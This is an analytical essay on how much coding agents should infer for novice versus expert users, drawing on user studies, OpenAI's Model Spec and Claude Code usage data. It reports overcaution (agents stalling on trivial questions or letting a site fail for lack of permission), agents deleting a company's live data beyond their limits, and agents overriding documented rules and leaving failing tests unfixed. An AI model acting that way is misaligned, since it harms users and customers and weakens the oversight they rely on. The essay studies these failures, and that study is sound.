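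The formula above leads to a similar conclusion. When an engineer doesn't mention an optional extra that they would normally mention, their silence is strong evidence that they don't want it. But nearly everyone wants each customer to be charged only once, and hardly anyone thinks to say so. With q at 0.99 and m at 0.2, there is about a 99% chance that an engineer who doesn't mention this requirement still wants it. The agent should infer it for the engineer just as it would for the shop owner.

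An agent can also investigate a project without changing it. Reading the payment records adds nothing to what the engineer must review, and a retry that first checks whether the order has been charged may be only a few lines longer than one that doesn't. The agent could investigate just as thoroughly for the novice and the engineer, then leave out the optional extras for the engineer. This keeps part of latitude by need, but the agent would treat the two users much less differently than the view first seemed to require.

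### Guesses that a novice cannot check

The case for inferring more for novices assumes that the agent's guess is better than nothing, which is less certain when the user can't evaluate it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in eight AI-generated analyses of sales data, using plain-language explanations instead of code. Despite repeated warnings to expect mistakes and a bonus for the best performers, the participants didn't catch any of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones.

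Clearer explanations helped in at least one case. An analysis that should have covered prices from $800 to $1,200 had tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, which laid out the explanation in separate steps, eight of nine noticed. When the researchers added two alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. So a novice may be able to correct a simple assumption if the agent states it plainly, but the detail that an engineer would appreciate can make this harder. The samples are small, and checking a sales analysis isn't quite the same as checking an app.

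One response is that the agent should leave a gap and let the novice notice it, which works for some gaps. If the booking page has no cancel button, the shop owner will find out when a customer phones to cancel. If the agent adds a button and also invents a policy of full refunds up to the last minute, the owner sees a button that works and may not learn about the policy until the shop has paid refunds. Here the guess is worse than the gap, because the missing button would have made the owner think about refunds.

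Other gaps are as hard to notice as a bad guess. Virk and Liu's participants flagged explicit errors more often than omissions, and none noticed that one analysis left out variables it should have included. The owner would also see no sign of a missing access rule. Leaving the rule out amounts to silently guessing that anyone may read the bookings, so the agent might as well make a better guess.

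The case for inferring more for novices depends on how well agents use the evidence they have. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at their partial requests. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own and defended it through later deliveries. In 21, a test the agent ran showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. In another ten, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it. An engineer reading the changes might catch these mistakes, but a shop owner would discover them only through their consequences, and even then they might not be fully fixed. When the simulated owners reported a problem, the frontier models fixed the underlying requirement in their next delivery only 37% to 59% of the time.

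An agent can't find some answers in the project. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026) points out that non-technical users often haven't thought through the design of what they are asking for, so an agent can fill the gaps with something that works but isn't what they wanted. For example, payment records can show that an order has been charged, but not whether the owner wants to offer refunds. The post recommends helping users work out what they want before any code exists, which depends on whether they can answer the agent's questions. The argument for inferring more when users need more help is much more convincing for access rules and double charges, where the right answer hardly depends on the owner's taste.

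The evidence on over-editing also raises a problem for this view. An engineer mainly loses the time it takes to read an unneeded change, and can delete it. A novice who doesn't read the code doesn't spend that time, but the change goes into the app unexamined, and most of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found altered what the program did. Over-editing could therefore harm novices more than engineers.

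## The case for the reverse: more latitude for experienced users

Engineers can usually find and remove an unwanted change, but novices often can't. On the view called latitude by competence, a coding agent should therefore guess most freely for users who can direct it well and catch its mistakes. For novices, it should work in smaller steps, make its choices visible and protect them from errors they cannot see.

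If the earlier request to "clean up the inactive users" comes from an engineer who knows the database, the agent could pick a cut-off date, write the script, try it on a copy and report at the end. If the date is wrong, the engineer can see it in the script and change it. For the shop owner, the agent would first list by name the accounts it considers inactive, then hide them, and delete nothing until the app had run without them for a while. The owner never has to make a technical decision, but sees each choice while it is still easy to reverse.

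The agent can still investigate as thoroughly for the owner as for the engineer. Latitude by competence and latitude by need differ on what the agent should do with an uncertain guess that the user can't check. Expertise has two opposing effects in the cost model, and latitude by competence gives more weight to the errors that novices miss.

### What 400,000 sessions show about expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how expertise changes work with an agent. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model, not a researcher, read the transcripts and rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model looked at how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude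 to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude the user.

The rating measures a user's expertise at the task, not their general experience. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

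The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

Claude did more per prompt for users rated as more expert. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and a typical expert prompt to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output per prompt.

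Users with more expertise also got better results. The success rates below compare sessions matched on kind of work, value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. "Verified success" means that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved set of code changes) or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contains clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

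| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate upward |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate upward |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate upward |
| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

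Most of the gain in success comes between novice and intermediate users, and experts do only slightly better than intermediates. If success should guide how much latitude users get, the agent should treat novices differently from everyone else, but it has little reason to give experts more latitude than intermediates.

Some of the novices' shortfall may come from how expertise and success were measured. A shop owner who never runs tests and closes the window once the booking page works leaves little hard evidence of success. The expertise and success ratings also come from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. And Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

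The case for giving an agent more latitude with experienced users assumes that they can recover from its bad guesses, so the figures on troubled sessions matter most here. Experts did recover more often. Their troubled sessions were also worth about twice as much by Anthropic's estimate, so they were probably stuck on harder problems. But the figures include only trouble that left a trace, such as an error message or a complaint, so a session in which nobody noticed a missing access rule would count as a success.

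Occupation mattered much less than task expertise. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. Among sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. Whether someone is an engineer or a "vibe coder" is therefore a poor proxy for task expertise. An agent that granted latitude by job title would restrict the accountant and trust a games engineer's judgment on payment timeouts. The shop owner can even be an expert on one part of a request, such as which bookings deserve a refund, and a novice on another, such as who can read the database. Granting latitude by task expertise assumes that the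 agent can recognize it early enough to act on it, whereas Anthropic's model had the whole transcript to read.

### Long runs are not the same as wide guesses

Agents do more per prompt for experts, and experts succeed more often. These figures don't show that agents should do more on their own for experts, because an agent can run for a long time without going beyond what the request says.

An agent may take more actions for an experienced user and still guess less. Suppose an engineer asks it to archive every account with no login since January, keep the invoices, try the change on a copy first and run the tests. The agent may take a dozen actions with hardly anything left to guess. The owner's request to "clean up the inactive users" may take only five actions, but the agent has to guess everything the engineer spelled out.

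Experts do seem to write requests like the engineer's, though this is partly by definition, since precise directions are one of the signals of expertise in Anthropic's rating. The blog post *two things i believe about coding agents* (2026), based on conversations with a range of development teams, argues that talented developers underrate the knowledge they bring to an agent, and bets that their prompts are relatively specific. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work, so even a short request from an experienced user may rest on instructions already in place.

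*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. Non-developers were less likely than both other groups to say they give the AI detailed context, such as data or examples, and more likely to say they let it generate most or all of the code with little intervention. If current practice were a guide to what agents should do, this would support more latitude for novices instead.

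In Anthropic's data, Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. So some long runs do involve a lot of guessing, and counting actions doesn't separate them from runs on detailed instructions. Anthropic only observed sessions, so finding out whether experts are better served by a freer agent would take an experiment in which agents get the same incomplete requests from users of different expertise and researchers vary how freely the agents guess. Experts' better record after a session runs into trouble supports giving them more latitude more strongly than the length of their runs does, because it bears directly on how much a wrong guess hurts them.

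### How supervision changes with practice

People who use an agent a lot come to supervise it differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this in Claude Code, measuring experience by the number of sessions a user had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

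As users gained experience, they gave Claude Code more freedom and also corrected it more, which is what a defender of latitude by competence would hope for. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because practice with Claude Code isn't the same as skill at the task, and people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up after ten. Claude Code's default setting also required approval for each action, so part of the rise in freedom may come from people discovering how to change it. Experienced users still left about nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

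Claude also limited itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to seek approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The shop owner can seldom do that, and can choose between two approaches only if the agent describes them in terms of what customers would notice.

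Anthropic has since changed the default for users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, they now start in auto mode, which doesn't rely on their manual review, so newcomers begin with much of the freedom that experienced users used to choose. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. This suggests that asking novices to approve more commands would protect them very little, though it doesn't refute the case for giving more competent users more latitude.

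### Do experienced users catch the mistakes?

Experience seems to make people more careful with code. About 45% of the professionals whom Fawzy and colleagues surveyed said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again instead of debugging. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code. The median was 4 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 2 for professionals.

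All three groups gave similar answers about how fragile AI-generated code is and how well it hides deeper problems, so awareness doesn't explain the difference. Non-developers know in general that the code may be wrong, but are less able to do anything about it. Telling the shop owner again that AI can make mistakes would add little. To help, an agent has to point to the particular choice that may be wrong and explain how to check it.

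The gaps between the groups were modest, explaining roughly 5% to 7% of the variation in answers about debugging. They also had more to do with practice than with the group people put themselves in. Group membership no longer reliably predicted behaviour in a regression that included how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how much they coded in other ways. Each step up in weekly coding outside vibe coding raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15%. People also classified themselves inconsistently, with 25 of 96 choosing a different group when asked again about four weeks later. The answers are self-reported, and professionals may be readier to claim that they check everything.

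Records from real projects show a similar pattern. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, that agents had helped write for open-source projects. It compared core developers, roughly the top fifth by how much of a project's earlier work they had written or reviewed, with peripheral ones. Core developers more consistently made sure changes passed the project's automated checks before accepting them, while peripheral developers were more likely to accept changes without running any checks. But together, the two groups accepted about 74% of the agents' work without modifying it.

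Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its other actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

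Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure people or halt operations, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

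These answers undermine the assumption that users who have earned latitude will catch the agent's mistakes. An engineer who reads every line may well notice that the agent chose the wrong cut-off date. The same engineer may approve, without checking, the command that runs the script on the live database, and reading the code later will not reveal that it ran in the wrong place. A user's competence is therefore a much stronger reason to give an agent more latitude over what to build and how to build it than over side effects.

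Inspecting the changed lines was one habit that did go with more careful approvals. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. When deciding how far to rely on a user, an agent could look at what they check instead of how much they seem to know.

### Latitude can wear away understanding

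A user's ability to check an agent's work may also decline as the agent does more of it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a small web game, a five-by-five variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both systems ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. The students then answered questions about their own code and extended the game without the agent.

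The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood less of what they had made.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

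The largest gap is the least worrying, since people naturally recognise code they typed themselves. The question about purpose matters more for catching a wrong guess, and the agent's users scored 23 points lower on it. But they were just as good at predicting how a change would affect the game, which also helps with spotting mistakes. When both groups had to extend the game without the agent, they did about equally well, because the agent's users started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects cancelled out.

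Among students who used the agent, those who did better on a preliminary quiz understood their code better, but their first version of the game was no more accurate than the other students'. It is therefore hard to tell from a finished program whether its owner could check the next change to it.

How the students used the agent also mattered. Those who reviewed and accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. These groups had only seven and six students, and the careful reviewers had also scored higher on the quiz. Comparing students by how they wrote prompts largely avoids the difference in quiz scores, which were almost the same for both groups. Those who translated the requirements into technical terms averaged 74%, and those who pasted them in averaged 65%.

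If the effect lasts beyond a single session, giving engineers more latitude because they know the code would leave them knowing it less well after some months. An agent that used an old estimate of the user's expertise would then be relying on a check that no longer works. However, the experiment lasted about two hours, and all the students could program, with more than five years' experience on average. It can't show how quickly engineers lose their understanding of a large project, or what happens to a shop owner who never understood the code.

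### Is it paternalistic to hold back for novices?

A critic could say that this view gives the least help to the people who have the most to gain. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers gave a median answer of 5 out of 5 to the statement that vibe coding lets them build software they could not have built otherwise, while professionals gave 3. A slower agent delays an engineer, but it may prevent the owner from getting an app at all. Users also seem willing to accept the loss of understanding. Even the students who had worked with the chatbot preferred to use the agent in future, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. One asked, "What's the point of learning all this". An adult who builds an app for their own shop is surely entitled to take some risks with it.

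Defenders can reply that people have not chosen to take a risk they don't know about. If the agent deletes 400 accounts without mentioning that this will also delete the customers' future bookings, it makes the decision for the owner and does not respect their autonomy. Telling the owner first leaves them free to choose any option, including deleting the accounts anyway. The owner also cannot consent on behalf of the customers whom a mistake would harm.

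This reply works for measures that inform the user, but less well for those that withhold work for the user's own good. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could respond to "lazy" prompts by nudging users to review their code and rewrite the request in technical terms before continuing. That may suit a student, but it would require the shop owner to learn the programming they were using the agent to avoid. Fawzy and colleagues propose a milder approach. The agent would point out likely errors, explain how to evaluate the code and say where it is unsure, and it would do all this more for beginners than for experts.

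Even informative steps take time. Anthropic warns in its autonomy study that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Small steps are worth the owner's time once customers depend on the app, but the complaint would have been fair if the agent had insisted on showing each choice in the trial version.

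## The case for letting the stakes decide, whoever is asking

Small steps waste the shop owner's time in a trial app but are worthwhile once customers depend on the app, so perhaps how much a coding agent should infer depends more on the software than on the person asking. According to the view called latitude by stakes, the agent should infer freely where a wrong guess would do little harm or be easy to reverse, and stop where it could do lasting damage. It should follow the same rule for the shop owner and the engineer.

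A customer who turns up for a booking that no longer exists is just as badly off whether a novice or an engineer made the request. Users who face too many questions stop reading them, so an agent should save its questions for the steps that could do real harm.

A change is reversible if someone can undo it fully and with little effort. Irreversible changes are often harmful, but deleting an empty temporary folder is permanent and harms nobody. One command can reverse a change to every price on a live booking page, but anyone who booked in the meantime has paid the wrong price. The agent therefore has to consider whether it can undo the consequences as well as the change.

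The stakes also vary within a single job. An agent cleaning up inactive users in a live database can safely choose a cut-off date, write a script and try it on a copy. Only the last step, running the script on the real accounts, calls for caution, so the labels "prototype" and "production" are at best a rough guide to how careful the agent should be.

### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

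OpenAI has written much of this view into its *Model Spec*. In September 2025 it added two principles for agents, one on the scope of their autonomy and one on side effects, and compared an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires the assistant and the user to share a clear understanding of that scope. A good scope gives the assistant no more access than it needs, settles the most consequential uncertainties about what the user wants, and spares the user from confirming trivial actions.

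The assistant must stay within the scope even if going beyond it seems best for the user. If it can't finish the task that way, or if a wider scope would give much better results, it should tell the user and ask for approval. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until it has a new one. The same limits apply to any agents it delegates work to.

A setting can establish an assistant's scope without a conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks for a memory leak to be fixed. The assistant edits the code at once and reports what it did. In another, a user asks it to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant first lists what it would book, says it will assume non-stop flights, and proposes a $4,000 budget. The user can undo the code edit in a moment, but might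 not get the money back for the flights.

Within the scope, the assistant should tailor its actions narrowly to the objective and minimise the chance of lasting harm from something the user may not have intended to allow. It should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to anyone. Before an irreversible step, it should prepare in case the plan fails or someone stops it halfway. It can back up the data, do a dry run that changes nothing, record what it does and how to reverse it, and keep its work easy for others to follow and interrupt.

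For the owner's 400 inactive accounts, narrow tailoring would mean blocking the logins without touching bookings or sending emails. The dry run would list the accounts the agent was about to block, and the record would include instructions for unblocking them.

If the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This can mean acting on an interpretation that is probably wrong. For example, the assistant might archive accounts that the owner probably wants deleted, because the owner can still delete them later.

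Neither principle mentions the user's skill. But elsewhere in the *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells the assistant to interpret instructions using context, background knowledge and the user's history. Who is asking can therefore affect how the assistant interprets a request, but the stakes still limit how it acts on that interpretation.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's notes on its next three revisions list no changes to these principles. A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Minimising harm is one of the new version's five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action.

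OpenAI also lowered the principle on side effects from root level, where no user or developer can override a rule, to user level. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the changelog line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and regrets the change, but adds that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

A user can override a user-level rule only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override only weaker guidelines, such as those on tone, as OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). An agent therefore shouldn't become less careful about side effects because someone writes like an engineer. It may do so if the user tells it to, and the shop owner can give that instruction as easily as the engineer can. This is in tension with letting the stakes decide how much latitude the agent has, because "just delete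 them and don't check with me" doesn't make the deletion any easier to reverse, and the customers haven't agreed to it.

A related rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. OpenAI wrote this rule with tests of AI models in mind, but it would suit coding agents too, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's live data was supposed to be working in a test environment.

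### Reversible assumptions in practice

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers, includes similar sample instructions. The model should "make reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and carry on. It should stop to clarify only if the task's scope changes significantly, something concrete blocks progress, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive.

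These instructions mostly push the model to do more. OpenAI has noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, whereas the older models that Ji and colleagues tested mostly guessed. The steps the model can take by itself include making a separate copy of the project to work in, resolving conflicts between two sets of changes, and drafting a pull request, and a person can discard the result of any of these. The instructions describe what OpenAI recommends, not how every GPT-6.2 agent behaves, because developers can leave them out.

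In the shop owner's live app, the recommendation would divide the clean-up roughly like this:

| Step | If the step turns out to be wrong | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Take "inactive" to mean no login for a year | The owner names a different period | Assume it and say so |
| Write a script and run it on a copy of the database | The agent discards the copy | Go ahead |
| Block 400 logins in the live app | The agent unblocks them, but some customers may have tried to book meanwhile | Unclear |
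| Delete the accounts and their bookings | Restoring a backup loses whatever has changed since | Stop and ask |
| Email the 400 customers | Nobody can unsend the emails | Stop and ask |

Blocking the logins is the hardest step to classify. The agent can unblock them in seconds, but it can't bring back a customer who has gone to another shop. It could first check how many of the 400 have upcoming bookings. If none do, the harm from a mistake is probably slight, and the agent could block the logins and report the change.

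The condition that the user "needs" to make a decision is also open to interpretation. Someone could argue that the owner should always decide what counts as inactive, and then the agent would have to stop at the first row. The instructions make most sense if the user needs to decide only when a wrong choice would be hard to correct.

### New code and existing code

An agent that can't see the stakes directly may rely on something easier to observe. Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal coding agent, has used the age of the project. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, a comparison by the software company nilenso, quotes from Codex CLI's system prompt, the model's standing instructions. If the user is starting something "brand new", the model should "feel free to be ambitious" and creative. In an existing codebase, it should do exactly what the user asks "with surgical precision" and avoid unnecessary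 changes, such as renaming files or variables.

OpenAI didn't use this wording for every model. According to nilenso, the prompt for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex was half as long as the one for the general-purpose GPT-5.2 and left out the sections on autonomy and ambition. nilenso suspects that OpenAI had trained the coding model to work autonomously instead. If so, users could no longer read the rule that shaped its behaviour. The passage nilenso quotes from Claude Code's prompt limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", without distinguishing between old and new projects.

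The age of the code is a reasonable stand-in for stakes, because an existing codebase is more likely to have users, data and other people working on it, but it can be badly misleading. The rule also has a justification unrelated to stakes, which is that existing code shows how its owner likes things done, so the agent has less need to invent.

Suppose the shop owner opens an empty folder and asks for a script to tidy the phone numbers in the live customer database. Because the project is new, the agent takes more liberties and adds a step that merges customers with the same number. The script then turns parents and children who share a phone into one customer and mixes their bookings together.

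Suppose an engineer returns to a ten-year-old recipe website that runs only on their laptop, with every earlier version saved, and asks the agent to fix the search box. The agent repairs one function but leaves in place the outdated library that will break the search box again next month, even though the engineer would have been happy for the agent to rewrite half the site.

The engineer can fix their problem with one more request, while the owner might need days to fix theirs, if they notice it at all. OpenAI could avoid the worse mistake by applying the age rule only to how the agent writes code, and the rules on side effects to what the code does to data. The agent could then be as inventive as it wanted in writing the script, but would have to stop before running it on the customer database. This works only if the agent can tell that the database is live.

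### Guesses that become harder to undo

A wrong guess takes time to correct even when it is reversible. With everything else in the cost model unchanged, the agent should ask even in a prototype if correcting a mistake would take the novice more than about nine minutes or the engineer more than about six.

Many guesses pass that point as later work builds on them. Suppose the agent assumes that each appointment in the booking app has one customer. On the first day, changing that assumption means editing one table. A month later, the calendar, reminders and invoices all rely on it, and an owner who wants to offer group classes needs much of the app rewritten.

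The stakes can also rise after the agent has guessed. A missing access rule harms nobody while the trial app holds twenty invented accounts, but if nobody adds the rule before launch, the app exposes the bookings of 3,000 real customers.

The best reply is that an agent should judge how hard a choice will be to reverse over the time it is likely to stay in place. Even in a prototype, it should ask about the few choices that much of the later work will depend on, such as how the app organises its data, and guess about colours and wording. It should ask early, while the answer is still useful. It can also keep a list of its assumptions for the owner to review before the first real customer signs up.

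This makes the rule harder to apply, because the agent has to predict which prototypes will stay in use. But the agent can ask whether real customers will ever use the prototype, and the shop owner can answer that as well as any engineer. If the answer is no, the agent can go back to guessing.

### Who has to do the undoing

A change is reversible only if someone can undo it, and that depends on the user. If an agent breaks the booking page, an engineer can restore the previous version with one command, but the shop owner may not know that a previous version exists. Restoring a deleted table is harder, since somebody has to find the backup and recover the old accounts without losing the bookings made since. The same deletion can be a nuisance to the engineer and permanent for the owner, so a rule that was supposed to ignore expertise ends up depending on it.

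In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks the assistant to prefer changes it can easily reverse over changes the user would have to reverse. The user then only has to ask the agent to undo a change. This is a good approach, but the agent must still have the records and access to do that, perhaps weeks later.

The owner also has to notice a mistake before asking the agent to undo it, however good the agent is at undoing things. As an invented example, suppose an engineer notices 90% of wrong guesses and can undo 95% of those, so they correct about 86% in all. The owner notices 30% and, working alone, can undo half of those, or 15% of the total. If the agent does the undoing and succeeds 95% of the time, the owner's total rises only to about 29%, because they still miss 70% of the wrong guesses.

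Someone who thinks the stakes should set the agent's latitude could accept this and have the agent assume that every user will notice little and can undo nothing. The agent would then always make a backup, describe the change in plain language and keep a way to reverse it. Most of these precautions would barely inconvenience an engineer. Being asked about changes they could easily have checked and reversed themselves would inconvenience them more, so ignoring expertise matters more when the agent decides whether to stop and ask than when it chooses precautions.

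### Urgent repairs

Waiting for an answer can itself do harm. Suppose the shop's checkout fails on a Saturday morning, and each minute of downtime costs the shop as much as half an hour of the owner's time. In the cost model, asking the owner about a production system prevents an expected loss of 168 minutes of the owner's time. With the checkout down, asking is worthwhile only if the owner replies within about five and a half minutes.

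In its account of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the guidance on side effects as considerations to balance against other aims, including finishing the task quickly and effectively. An agent would be applying the guidance badly if it let the shop lose a day's sales while it waited for permission to restart a server.

Urgent problems also often have a reversible fix. The agent could restore the last working version of the checkout, or let customers book now and pay at the shop. Either would stop most of the losses and leave time to find the cause. An agent in a hurry should avoid repairs like the retry module that charges customers twice. If it does need an answer from the user, it can keep working while it waits. In *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI suggests giving the model a tool that sends the user a question while the model continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply.

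The owner can also settle some of these questions in advance, such as by letting the agent restore yesterday's version at any time but never alter customer records. But such a list doesn't always cover emergencies. If the server's disk is nearly full, the only way to keep the site running may be to delete something. Under the October 2025 rules, an agent that couldn't reach the owner and whose agreed scope didn't cover deletions would have to let the site go down, even if it was almost certain that the old log files were useless.

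## The case for uniform behaviour that users adjust themselves

A fourth view is that the agent shouldn't form an opinion of the person it is working for, as it must to adjust latitude by need or competence. Under this view, if the shop owner and the engineer both type "clean up the inactive users" about the same app, the agent should handle the request the same way unless one of them has changed a visible setting.

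The main advantage of uniform behaviour is that people can learn what the agent will do. Someone who has seen it choose a cut-off date knows to check the date next time. An engineer can write a request for the owner to paste in and expect it to work as it did on the engineer's machine. If the agent had instead silently judged the engineer an expert and the owner a novice, the same request might lead it to deactivate 400 accounts for the engineer but ask the owner a series of questions. Neither would know why the results differed, and they could hardly correct the agent's estimate of their expertise without seeing it.

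Uniform behaviour is also easier to test. If an agent recognises five levels of expertise, the company has to test five versions of each behaviour, as well as the cases where the agent misjudges a user's level. When a customer reports that the agent deleted something, the company also has to work out how the agent had classified that customer at the time.

A uniform agent can still treat commands differently. If it stops every user before a mass deletion, it is behaving uniformly, so this view is compatible with much of the case for adjusting behaviour to the stakes.

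### Written defaults and good judgment

OpenAI defends written defaults in the *Model Spec* with the example of a request for code that doesn't specify the style of answer. The assistant could explain the code in detail or just provide code that runs. In theory it could work out which is better from broader principles, but OpenAI considers this impractical to do on the fly and thinks it makes the model less predictable. OpenAI therefore writes down a default, which developers can remove or adapt. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also promises that personalization in its own consumer products can override only guidelines, the weakest kind of rule. The assistant may pick up a user's preferred tone from earlier conversations, but it shouldn't conclude from them that it can be careless with the user's data.

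In its later account of the document, OpenAI points out that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Specific guidance makes its responses to similar prompts more consistent. OpenAI doesn't want defaults on truthfulness and objectivity to "quietly drift based on vibes", and an agent that took more liberties because a message was full of jargon would be drifting in much the same way.

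OpenAI argues that more capable models still need defaults. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but it doesn't determine which trade-off people want. OpenAI also concedes that explicit rules will never cover everything, and that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on skills such as tracking what a user intends over time.

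Anthropic makes a similar comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion. Askell and Carlsmith say clear rules are predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to manipulate. But they also say rules can't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They think rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation.

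A coding agent can have three reasons to run the same checks for every user by default. Deleting a live database does serious damage. A few lines of text may not be enough to judge a stranger's expertise. And if the agent checked less whenever the user sounded like an engineer, people who found the checks tedious would soon learn to write that way.

Askell and Carlsmith nonetheless favour judgment in general, partly because Claude is highly capable, and people trust experienced professionals to use their judgment instead of a checklist. Their other reason is that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its broader idea of itself. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even where this doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs.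 A coding model trained to ask before every choice could presumably come to see itself the same way.

This second reason is weaker against a setting that the harness enforces. If the software around the model blocks a database command until the user approves it, nobody has to train the model to be overcautious. The model can still judge what the owner meant, while a fixed rule limits what it can do.

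### Settings that already control latitude

Claude Code has six permission modes, and the status bar in the terminal shows which one is active. The table is based on Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files, but asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the working folder and runs simple file commands there, including deletions |
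| Plan | Reads, explores and writes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it |
| Auto | Carries out most actions, while a second model reviews the riskier ones and blocks some |
| Don't ask | Takes only actions that need no approval or that the user has approved in advance, and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Does almost everything immediately |

Most of these modes limit side effects but don't change how the agent interprets a request. Plan mode is the exception because it lets the owner object to the agent's reading of "inactive". Users reject plans far more often than single commands.

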